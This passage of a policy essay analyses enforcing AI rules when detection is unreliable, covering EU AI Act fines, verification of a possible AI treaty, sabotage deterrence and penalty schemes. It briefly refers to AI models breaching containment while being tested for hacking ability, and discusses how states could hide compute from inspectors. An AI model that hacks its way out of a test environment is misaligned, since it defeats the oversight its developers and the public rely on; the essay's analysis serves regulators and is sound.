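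In both cases, the full evidence was less reassuring than the published evidence, so a regulator that relied on public documents would have formed too favourable a view. Two cases at one company don't prove that developers generally hide bad news. Anthropic also chose to let METR look, and its reason for the redactions may be sound. The AI Act's confidentiality rules help because a company can show the Commission sensitive material without showing its competitors. METR had no legal right to see anything, and an auditor that depends on a company's permission may worry about losing access after a harsh review.

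### What the maximum fines mean

Consider a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million. It earns California's $1 million maximum in less than half an hour, although several violations could bring several fines. (The EU's €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

Suppose this developer could release a model a month earlier by skipping a risk assessment, and that the model would raise its turnover by 10%. The extra month would add about €167 million in sales. By the deterrence condition, even a €600 million fine deters the company only if the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by at least 28 percentage points. A regulator can easily achieve that when checking whether a document is missing, but perhaps not when judging whether an assessment was good enough. Deterrence is somewhat easier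 than this calculation suggests, because the company would gain less in profit than in sales.

A temporary ban could cost a developer more than the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears to establish a violation before a full examination. If a fifth of the developer's turnover comes from the EU, a three-month ban on its main product could cost it up to €1 billion. The penalty that requires the least proof might therefore be the most expensive. Such a ban can be justified when the danger is immediate, but a mistaken one would also deprive customers of a useful product, and the company might never recover the users who switched to a competitor.

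A company that faces a fine has better protection. It receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It can see the documents cited in the findings, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts can see the whole file without redactions. The company's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a technical mistake, therefore see less of the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The risk of an increase may discourage some justified appeals as well as weak ones.

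### Strict enforcement or caution?

Supporters of strict enforcement point out that a frontier model could harm millions of people who had no say in its development. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to verify what companies declare about their computing and test results. Kaplow's argument about standards of proof partly supports them, since weak evidence can justify a penalty when a violation would be disastrous. A wrongful fine also harms a large company less than a wrongful expulsion harms a student.

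But Kaplow's conclusion holds only if few valuable activities resemble the violation, and safety testing often resembles it. To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, and the summer's breaches happened during tests. If the Commission punished every such accident, developers might run fewer dangerous tests or publish fewer unflattering results. The Commission would then lose some of its best evidence without making the models any safer.

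The AI Office has promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's initial response to the OpenAI breach as "silence". Caution can also cause delay, because a company that expects months of correspondence has little reason to hurry.

The case for strictness is strongest where the Commission can easily prove a violation, as when a company ignores a request or blocks an evaluation. An innocent company can avoid those penalties by cooperating. Caution is most justified when experts disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate, and the Commission could then order a better assessment before it considers a fine. A mistaken order would waste some of the company's time but would not be a finding that it broke the rules. The Commission could use its access to the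 model to check whether the new assessment was any better.

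## How should states act on uncertain evidence that an AI treaty was broken?

A state that sees an uncertain sign of a treaty violation should usually ask for more evidence first and impose penalties only when several independent signs indicate a violation. No government has tested this advice on AI, because no treaty limiting frontier AI development is in force.

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. When the two presidents met in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as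 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne reports that they are due to meet again in mid-December. Researchers have begun to design the checks that a treaty would need.

### What inspectors would check

A treaty could limit the chips a country owns, the data centres that house them, the computations they run or the research that makes training more efficient. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks on large-scale computing. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

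| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the state declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
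| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely mostly on people, whose evidence is often inconclusive. An employee may know that a project is secret without knowing whether it breaks the treaty.

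Several layers are useful only if they cover every way to cheat. A state could lie about what its declared data centres computed, or declare a forbidden computation and hope nobody noticed the problem. It could also run undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose whichever method is least likely to get it caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, the treaty's real detection rate is about 30%, and raising the 95% to 99% would achieve almost nothing. (The violator might still choose a riskier method if the safest one were much more expensive.)

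### Finding a hidden data centre

Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in detecting violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most facilities with at least as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

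The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows facilities of that size can be detected, but doesn't show that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research. But a state that broke a treaty would try to hide its facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

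Much smaller sites could still be used for serious violations of a strict treaty, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets a limit of 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, would reach that limit in 29 days if each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

Inspectors can also look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Tracking new chips is easier, because only a few companies can make them.

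Searching for smaller sites also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world had roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate sites, it would produce about 50 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres and 1,000 among 20,000 smaller ones.

### Checking research

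Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a treaty that limited only chips would become easier to break over time. But research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

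Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including sting operations, rewards for whistleblowers and automated reviews of companies' code. One of the most promising is for inspectors to review the code that runs on large, monitored clusters and ask where any unfamiliar technique came from. A new method is most valuable in a large training run, so a violator who developed one in secret might want to use it on such a cluster. These inspections wouldn't catch a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

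A sudden improvement in a country's models could be another warning sign, but a weak one, because researchers can't reliably predict how much a given amount of computing or data will improve a model. Monitoring people may be more practical while frontier research depends on a few tens of thousands of experts at most. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

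Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring of research for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Even honest inspectors could discourage permitted research if scientists couldn't tell what was banned.

### Combining several alarms

Suppose inspectors have three independent checks for the same kind of violation. Each detects 50% of violations and falsely flags 5% of states that comply. A violator has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of escaping all three, so at least one check detects it 87.5% of the time. A state that complies has an 85.7% chance (0.95³) of passing all three, so it has a 14.3% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

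Requiring two alarms gives a detection rate of 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³, or 50%, and a false positive rate of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The last column uses Bayes' rule and assumes a 10% chance of a violation before anyone checks.

| Inspectors act on | Violations detected | Compliers wrongly flagged | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 87.5% | 14.3% | 41% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.7% | 88% |
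| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 99% |

States can require stronger evidence for penalties than for questions or inspections. If exactly one check raises an alarm, the probability of a violation is 24%, which is enough to justify questions or an inspection but not a penalty. States could reserve penalties for two or more alarms.

They can also repeat the checks. If each round is independent, inspectors who require two alarms in the same round will detect 87.5% of continuing violations within three rounds and wrongly flag 2.2% of those who comply. Acting on any alarm in a single round has the same detection rate but produces more than six times as many false alarms. Repeating the checks takes time, however, and a forbidden training run could finish before the third round.

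The checks may also fail together, because satellite images and electricity records both depend on a data centre's heavy use of power. A violator that put its chips inside a working aluminium smelter might escape both, so an informant could be more useful than a second way to measure power.

### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Inspectors can't visit every site all the time. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reviews models of how they should choose their visits. A state will violate the treaty if inspectors never visit and comply if they always do, but once it complies, the inspectors will be tempted to save money by staying away. Because each side could exploit the other's predictable behaviour, both choose at random in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

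In a simplified version of the game, let g and f again be the gain from a violation and the penalty after an alarm. A visit costs the inspectors c, catching a violation is worth L to them, and a false accusation costs them e. They visit with probability p, and the state violates with probability q. The state has no preference between violating and complying when

pf(1 − α − β) = g

and the inspectors have no preference between visiting and staying away when

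q(1 − β)L = c + (1 − q)αe

For example, let g = 1, f = 4, c = 0.5, L = 10 and e = 5, and suppose each visit uses the three checks above.

| Inspectors act on | Chance of a visit, p | Chance of a violation, q |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm, if false alarms never happened | 29% | 6% |
| Any alarm | 34% | 13% |
| At least two alarms | 51% | 11% |

False alarms make both inspections and violations more likely. They weaken deterrence, so inspectors have to visit more often. Each visit may also lead to an embarrassing mistake, so inspectors are willing to visit only if a violation is more likely.

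The penalty f doesn't affect the violation rate q, because inspectors visit less often when the penalty is higher. Doubling f would halve the number of visits. Inspectors can avoid this by credibly committing in advance to respond to any alarm with a 35% chance of a visit, which makes the state better off always complying. They then have to keep making visits even though they expect to find nothing.

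A treaty can help them keep that promise by setting a quota of inspections. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. A quota also makes a visit less insulting, since the inspectors don't have to accuse anyone of cheating.

### Choosing a response

When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly serious steps. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site and then demand more intrusive access. In an emergency, they could demand that the suspected state switch off some or all of its AI chips. States could also impose a partial penalty to deter a rival from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish in full.

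Each response has different costs if the suspicion is wrong:

| Response | If the state complied | If the state violated |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | It loses a little time | It may hide the evidence |
| Challenge inspection | It may reveal secrets | Inspectors may find proof |
| Temporary pause | It loses computing time | It must stop work in declared data centres, but not in hidden ones |
| Suspension of benefits | It suffers an unfair loss and may leave the treaty | It loses some of what it gained by joining |
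| Sabotage | It may retaliate | The attack may delay its project |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Suppose it finds proof of 80% of real violations and wrongly finds a violation at 2% of innocent sites. After a single alarm in the example above, the probability of a violation is 24%, which is too low to justify most penalties. A positive inspection would raise it to 92% and a negative one would lower it to 6%, so an inspection could settle most such cases.

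Even if a treaty lets states demand an inspection when they suspect a violation, they may hesitate to do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. A request is in effect a public accusation, and the government that made it may look foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could include these visits in the quota of ordinary inspections, so that inspectors could investigate a suspicion without announcing it.

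States should consider a pause because it can stop a training run while inspectors investigate. Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, switching off 100,000 H100s for ten days would waste $48 million of computing time. The full cost would be higher if hospitals or businesses depended on those chips, but states could agree in advance to compensate a country that turned out to be innocent.

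States can suspend only benefits that they already provide. A threat to stop selling advanced chips to China would be weak. AsiaOne reports that the United States already restricts these sales and that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence. A treaty that gave its members better access to chips or shared medical research would give them more to lose.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

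A Cold War dispute shows how slowly consultation can work. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. This one was deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

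The two governments agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission and publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. It later refused to conclude a new strategic weapons treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the problem. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit the site in 1987 and stopped construction that year. In October 1989, its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

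Patience worked, and the United States neither abandoned the treaty nor attacked the site. But it could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and posed little immediate danger. The purpose of a data centre is similarly uncertain, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Training may take only a few months, so consultation alone would often be too slow. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to pause suspicious work during the talks.

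### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher form of deterrence that could operate without a treaty. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the project would give the rival a decisive advantage. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with physical strikes on data centres. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither should try to dominate.

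Critics object that unclear signals could start a conflict. A government would have to judge from intelligence reports whether a rival was close to a dangerous breakthrough. If it attacked after every alarm in the example above, about six in ten attacks would hit a state that had complied. A state could also mistake a training run that failed because of faulty hardware for sabotage, and retaliate.

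To reduce this danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that rivals explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and using AI-assisted inspections to show that projects are harmless. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists, because a frightened state may resort to it whether or not anyone endorses the idea.

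This reply is a good argument for clearer communication but a weaker one for relying on sabotage. Inspections would reduce mistakes only if rivals cooperated, and rivals willing to do that could also agree on responses milder than sabotage. The threat of sabotage may also make the evidence worse. A state that fears attack might move its chips underground or divide them among small sites, where inspectors would find them hardest to detect. Its rival might then see these precautions as a sign of guilt.

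The evidence needed to justify an attack depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If attacking an innocent state is 20 times as bad as failing to stop a violator, the probability of a violation has to exceed about 95%. In the example, it would take three alarms to reach that threshold, but only one violation in eight sets off all three. A government that thought a rival's success would be as disastrous as a mistaken attack would need a probability of only just over 50%, and might attack after two alarms.

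## Which penalty schemes work when detection is unreliable?

The best general protection for those who comply is a second, independent test before any penalty. This weakens deterrence only slightly, provided the two tests don't make the same mistakes. Other schemes suit particular rules. Escalation and reduced fines for self-reporting, for example, seem to have worked fairly well on polluting factories but would work poorly on students. When one violation could cause a catastrophe, the enforcer has to stop it before it does harm rather than rely on a penalty afterwards.

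### A second test

Suppose again that 1,000 of 10,000 submissions break a rule against AI. If a university penalises everyone the detector flags, it punishes 900 violators and 90 compliers. To deter violations, the penalty must exceed 1.12 times g, the gain from a violation.

Suppose that every flagged author takes a second test, such as an interview about the essay, which confirms 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. The university then punishes 720 violators and, on average, 4.5 compliers. The detection rate falls to 72% and the false positive rate to 0.05%, so the penalty must exceed g/(0.72 − 0.0005), or 1.39g. The second test reduces wrongful penalties twentyfold but requires a penalty about 24% higher.

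The university could reach the same false positive rate by raising the detector's threshold, but in the bell-curve model it would then catch only about 625 violators. The interview catches more because it adds new evidence, and it is practical because only 990 authors need one. Rizzolli and Saraceno accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for fewer costly punishments, and a second test achieves a better trade-off between the two than a higher threshold does.

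The benefit shrinks if the tests share errors. The last column of the table shows the number of compliers punished multiplied by the smallest penalty that deters violations.

| Scheme | Violators punished | Compliers punished | Smallest penalty that deters | Total loss to compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every flag | 900 | 90 | 1.12g | 101g |
| Raise the threshold | 625 | 4.5 | 1.60g | 7g |
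| Second test, independent errors | 720 | 4.5 | 1.39g | 6g |
| Second test confirms half of the wrong flags | 720 | 45 | 1.40g | 63g |
| Second test confirms every wrong flag | 720 | 90 | 1.41g | 127g |

The last scheme is worse than having no second test, because it punishes the same 90 compliers and lets another 180 violators escape. The smallest penalty that deters hardly changes across the last three rows, so a university that looked only at deterrence wouldn't notice that its second test had stopped protecting compliers.

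Even two very different tests can make the same mistake. A student who learned English from textbooks may write formal prose that triggers the detector, then struggle to discuss her essay aloud. An interviewer who has seen the detector's score of 98% may take every hesitation as a sign of guilt. The university can hide the score from interviewers and try the interview on students who wrote their essays under supervision to see how many fail.

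### Penalties scaled to the evidence

An enforcer could also give lighter penalties when the evidence is weaker. Lando (2004) argues for this in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, reasoning that punishing an innocent person is costly and deters nobody.

In his example, a potential offender foresees two kinds of trial, each with a 20% chance of taking place. In one, DNA makes the defendant's guilt 99% certain. In the other, a witness makes it 90% certain. If both lead to three years in prison, the offender's expected sentence is

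0.2 × 0.90 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 3 = 1.13 years

If the sentence is one year in the witness case and five in the DNA case, the expected sentence is 1.17 years. Deterrence rises by about 3%, although the courts impose the same total prison time. Across one trial of each kind, the total time innocent people can expect to serve falls from 0.33 years to 0.15.

Scaling is less attractive when some evidence is weak. In the bell-curve model, 201 violators and 81 compliers get a weak flag (a score between 2.33 and 3.09), while 699 violators and 9 compliers get a strong one. If a weak flag brings a fifth of the full penalty, the full penalty must be about 1.36g, and compliers lose 34g in total instead of 101g. But if the university ignores weak flags, compliers lose 13g, and the full penalty rises slightly, to 1.43g. Lando himself would keep a threshold below which the court acquits. Scaling is most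 useful above such a threshold, or where the law prevents the enforcer from raising the full penalty.

Courts resist the idea partly because it seems unfair to give two people different sentences for the same offence. Lando replies that the present system acquits some offenders and severely punishes others who did the same thing. A court that openly punished people on a 90% probability might also lose public trust, and a conviction would carry less stigma if nobody knew how certain it was. Lando takes the worry about trust seriously, but notes that many people would allow the death penalty, if at all, only when guilt is especially certain. Judges may already quietly scale sentences with their certainty of guilt. One judge told Lando they never do, and another thought they sometimes do.

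For AI rules, the main danger is that instructors will use light penalties as an easy way to settle cases with weak evidence. An instructor who would never fail a student over a borderline detector score might deduct ten marks, and an innocent student might not bother to appeal.

### Escalation after repeated flags

Many enforcers warn first and punish later. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a factory a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a valve error caused a leak. When it had another minor release in 2012, it paid double the usual fine. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

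*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a model of American factories to estimate what would happen without escalation. Pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage constant, regulators would have to raise fines by 519%. Escalation is efficient because many factories fix their problems to avoid the high fines, so regulators seldom have to impose them. These estimates come from simulations based on real inspections and fines, since no regulator has removed escalation from randomly chosen factories.

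Factories' violations are also easier to establish than AI use. In the simplest version of the model, given in an appendix, Blundell and colleagues assume that inspections reveal violations perfectly. With an unreliable detector, escalating penalties protect people who follow the rules only if wrong flags are random.

Suppose 9,000 honest students each submit ten essays, and the university punishes a student at the second flag. The detector's average false positive rate is 1%. In the first row of the table, every student has that rate. In the second, the detector flags 45% of the essays by 180 students because of their style, and 0.1% of the essays by everyone else.

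| False positive rate | Honest students flagged at least once | Honest students flagged at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 860 | 38 |
| Much higher for 180 students | 267 | 176 |

In the second case, almost everyone the university wrongly punishes belongs to the same small group. A student with that style has a 98% chance of being punished even if she never breaks the rule, and her repeated flags make her look like a persistent cheat.

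Escalation is also lenient towards occasional violators. A student who cheats on one essay out of ten has only about an 8% chance of a second flag, while a student who cheats on all ten is almost certain to get one. That may be acceptable for essays, where one violation does little harm. To protect honest students, the university should count a second flag only if it is based on a different kind of evidence.

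### Reversible remedies

While it is unclear whether someone broke a rule, the enforcer can choose a response that is easy to undo. An instructor might withhold a mark until the student has discussed the essay, and an AI company might switch off one capability rather than close the user's account.

Such remedies are too weak to deter cheating by themselves. If a flagged student only has to rewrite the essay, a cheat who is caught is about as well off as if she had obeyed the rule. With a 10% chance of escaping detection, she still gains on average by cheating. The university therefore needs a harsher penalty for confirmed violations, and can use the milder remedy while it looks for confirmation.

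How quickly the provider restores a suspended account also matters. A business that depends on an AI service might survive a two-day suspension but lose its customers during a two-month one, and restoring the account would not bring them back.

### Audits and records

An enforcer can require people to keep records of how they did their work, then check a random sample, rather than guess from the finished work whether they broke a rule. A student might keep her drafts, and a developer might keep its test results and a log of who approved a release.

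Good records reduce both kinds of error. They also reduce the gain from cheating, because a violator has to fake them. If inventing a convincing set of drafts takes half the time that a chatbot saved, the gain falls by half, and so does the penalty needed to deter. (This advantage will shrink if AI learns to produce convincing drafts too.)

If 2% of the 9,000 honest students lose their drafts, a university that treats missing drafts as proof of guilt would wrongly punish 180 students, twice as many as the detector wrongly flags. But if the penalty for missing drafts is much lighter than the penalty for using AI, violators will claim that they lost theirs. Interviewing students whose drafts are missing is better than either policy, because the interview replaces the missing evidence. Before students start work, the university must also tell them to keep their drafts, and it should ask for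 ordinary drafts rather than a recording of every keystroke.

Enforcers should generally announce how often they audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that people respond to the audit rate they expect, so if the rate is hidden and people underestimate it, audits deter less for the same cost.

The reliability of audits also depends on the auditor's incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose their own auditors and often paid them less than proper pollution tests would cost. Independent rechecks suggested that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit.

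For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. These auditors knew their work had a 20% chance of being independently rechecked, and in the second year their pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

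Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together.

### Self-reporting

An enforcer can offer a lower penalty to violators who come forward. Suppose a developer that conceals a violation has a 30% chance of a €10 million fine, an average loss of €3 million. If the fine for confessing is €2.9 million, confessing is slightly cheaper on average than hiding, and breaking the rule remains almost as unattractive as before. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages. The enforcer doesn't have to spend money on detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a known penalty instead of a gamble.

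Innocent people have little reason to accept this offer if nobody has accused them. After a flag, they may. Let r be the reduced penalty, f the full penalty, w the accused person's estimate of her chance of losing, and H the cost of contesting the case. She is better off confessing, guilty or not, if

r < wf + H

The second test confirms 80% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones. If the university offers students who confess 20% of the full penalty, and contesting a flag takes no time and causes no stress, violators accept and honest students refuse, because honest students would lose only 5% of the penalty on average by taking the test. But if the stress and lost time are as bad as losing another 20%, an honest student loses 25% by contesting and 20% by confessing. She may also confess if she overestimates her chance of losing, which is easy to do if the university doesn't publish its error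 rates.

False confessions also hide the detector's mistakes. If all 90 wrongly flagged students confessed, the university's records would show no false accusations. An enforcer should therefore reserve its best offer for people who come forward before they are flagged, and look for supporting evidence before accepting a confession from someone who has already been flagged.

Evidence from environmental enforcement tentatively supports self-reporting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that American firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance, and that regulators inspected them less. An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records, and no such effect at those with a history of problems. Self-reporting by a repeat violator may therefore be a poor reason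 for regulators to reduce scrutiny.

The violations that companies disclose also tend to be minor. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that disclosed violations to the EPA between 1998 and 2000 with a random sample of 551 whose violations were discovered in other ways. The disclosures were more likely to concern reporting failures than serious emissions. The study found no evidence that inspections made companies disclose more, although other research on American facilities has found that recent inspections do.

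Competition authorities rely heavily on confessions to uncover cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Under leniency policies, the first member to confess typically escapes the fine. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with better detection and deterrence. A laboratory experiment in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) suggests why. Players avoided cartels mainly because they feared that a partner would report them, and a high fine deterred them even when there was no chance of outside detection. Another experiment, in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues), found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Paying rewards to players who reported brought prices down to the competitive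 level.

Such programmes don't replace detection. According to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), applications for leniency in its member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. A later, broader OECD survey found that they rose by 58% in 2023 and fell by 20% in 2024. The earlier decline might mean that there were fewer cartels. It might also mean that authorities had come to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels, which left companies with less to fear. Richard Powers, an official in the US Justice Department, described severe penalties, fear of detection and predictable enforcement as the "cornerstones" of a leniency programme.

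### Rules that are easier to check

Sometimes the best solution is to change the rule. A university that can't tell who wrote an essay could require students to explain it in person, or move half of the marks to a supervised exam. The second change would halve the gain from submitting an AI-written essay, and so halve the penalty needed to deter it, even with the same detector. ACL similarly punished invented references whether or not AI had produced them.

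However, a rule that is easy to check may not achieve its purpose. Students can cite real papers that they have never read, and a developer can publish every required document without making its models safer. Supervised exams also measure something different from essays, and some students do badly under time pressure. Switching to such a rule is worthwhile if it still prevents most of the harm, or if the old rule was so hard to enforce that it prevented very little.

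### Which scheme for which rule?

For written work, universities and conferences should start with the rule itself, because a single violation does limited harm and authors can easily keep drafts. They can use a detector to decide whom to interview, but should reserve serious penalties for cases that the interview or drafts confirm. They shouldn't treat authors more harshly for repeated flags, because a detector may keep flagging the same honest people. Offering leniency for self-reporting does little, because a student who acted alone has no accomplice who might report them, and the offer may tempt frightened innocent students to confess.

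AI companies handle too many conversations to interview users, but they can respond in small steps. A company can refuse a request, then restrict a risky capability, and close the account only after a person has read the conversation in context. Escalation makes some sense because the company can look for a pattern across many conversations. But it should first check whether the pattern has an innocent cause, as when a toxicologist keeps asking about toxins. Verified access for such users would prevent many repeated errors. Confessions are of little use when a banned user can open another account.

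The environmental evidence applies best to frontier developers, which resemble factories in that they are few, deal with the same regulator for years and can afford to keep records. A regulator could assign their auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. It could also reduce fines for incidents that a developer reports promptly, and increase scrutiny after confirmed violations. Developers have many employees, so managers who hide a violation, like members of a cartel, must worry that somebody will report it. But the Gujarat auditors measured pollution with instruments, and a recheck could show that they were wrong. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safety assessment was adequate, so paying auditors for accuracy would be harder.

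States have no higher authority to punish them, so an AI treaty should rely on limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips in a data centre. As in the last section's example, penalties should wait for a second, independent sign of a violation. An initial amnesty could also be useful. If states could declare previously hidden chips without penalty for the first six months, inspectors would have a more accurate baseline, and a state found with hidden chips later would have a weaker excuse.

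### When one violation could be catastrophic

Deterrence works badly against violations that could kill very large numbers of people. The damage might exceed anything the violator could pay. A developer that believes its model is safe won't expect a penalty. A penalty that deters 99% of violations is still inadequate if the remaining 1% could be disastrous.

One alternative is prior approval, in which a developer may not train or release a dangerous type of model until a regulator has reviewed it. Suppose developers propose 100 such training runs a year, two of which are truly dangerous, and the review stops 90% of dangerous runs but wrongly delays 10% of safe ones. On average, it stops 1.8 dangerous runs and delays 9.8 safe ones. If each review costs $5 million and each wrongful delay costs $100 million, the total is $1.48 billion a year, or about $820 million for each dangerous run stopped.

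Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a dangerous run is to end in catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the system pays for itself when that chance is above about 1 in 1,200. Nobody can measure the chance well, and people who disagree about prior approval often disagree about it. Approval also favours large companies, which can afford to wait. The regulator may become too cautious, because the public will blame it for approving a model that causes a disaster but may never hear about a safe and useful model that it blocked. Deadlines for decisions and written reasons for refusals would help with both problems.

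Continuous monitoring lets work begin but is meant to catch a violation before it does harm. Suppose a training run takes 60 days and a daily check has a 5% chance of detecting a forbidden run. If the checks are independent, they will detect 95% of forbidden runs before the end. But if each check also has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of permitted runs will trigger at least one. Monitoring also exposes trade secrets, which a spy could steal by breaking into the monitoring system. Monitoring is no use against a violation that does its damage within minutes.

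An enforcer that sees a worrying sign can order a precautionary pause. In the last section's example, ten days without 100,000 chips cost $48 million. Suppose a dangerous run has a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 billion, and the pause would prevent it. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the run is dangerous exceeds 0.48%. More than 99% of the runs that only just meet this standard will be safe.

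Such weak evidence can justify a pause only if everyone understands that a pause is not a finding of guilt. The pause should end automatically unless the enforcer finds more evidence, and it shouldn't count as a flag if the developer comes under suspicion again. The enforcer should also compensate developers whose runs turn out to be safe. It should be wary of tips from competitors, who could use false alarms to slow down a rival.

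A system of approval and monitoring still needs penalties to make developers seek approval and leave the monitors on. Training without approval or disabling a monitor is much easier to prove than recklessness, and the enforcer can punish either one before anyone is hurt. The system and its penalties work only for projects the enforcer knows about.
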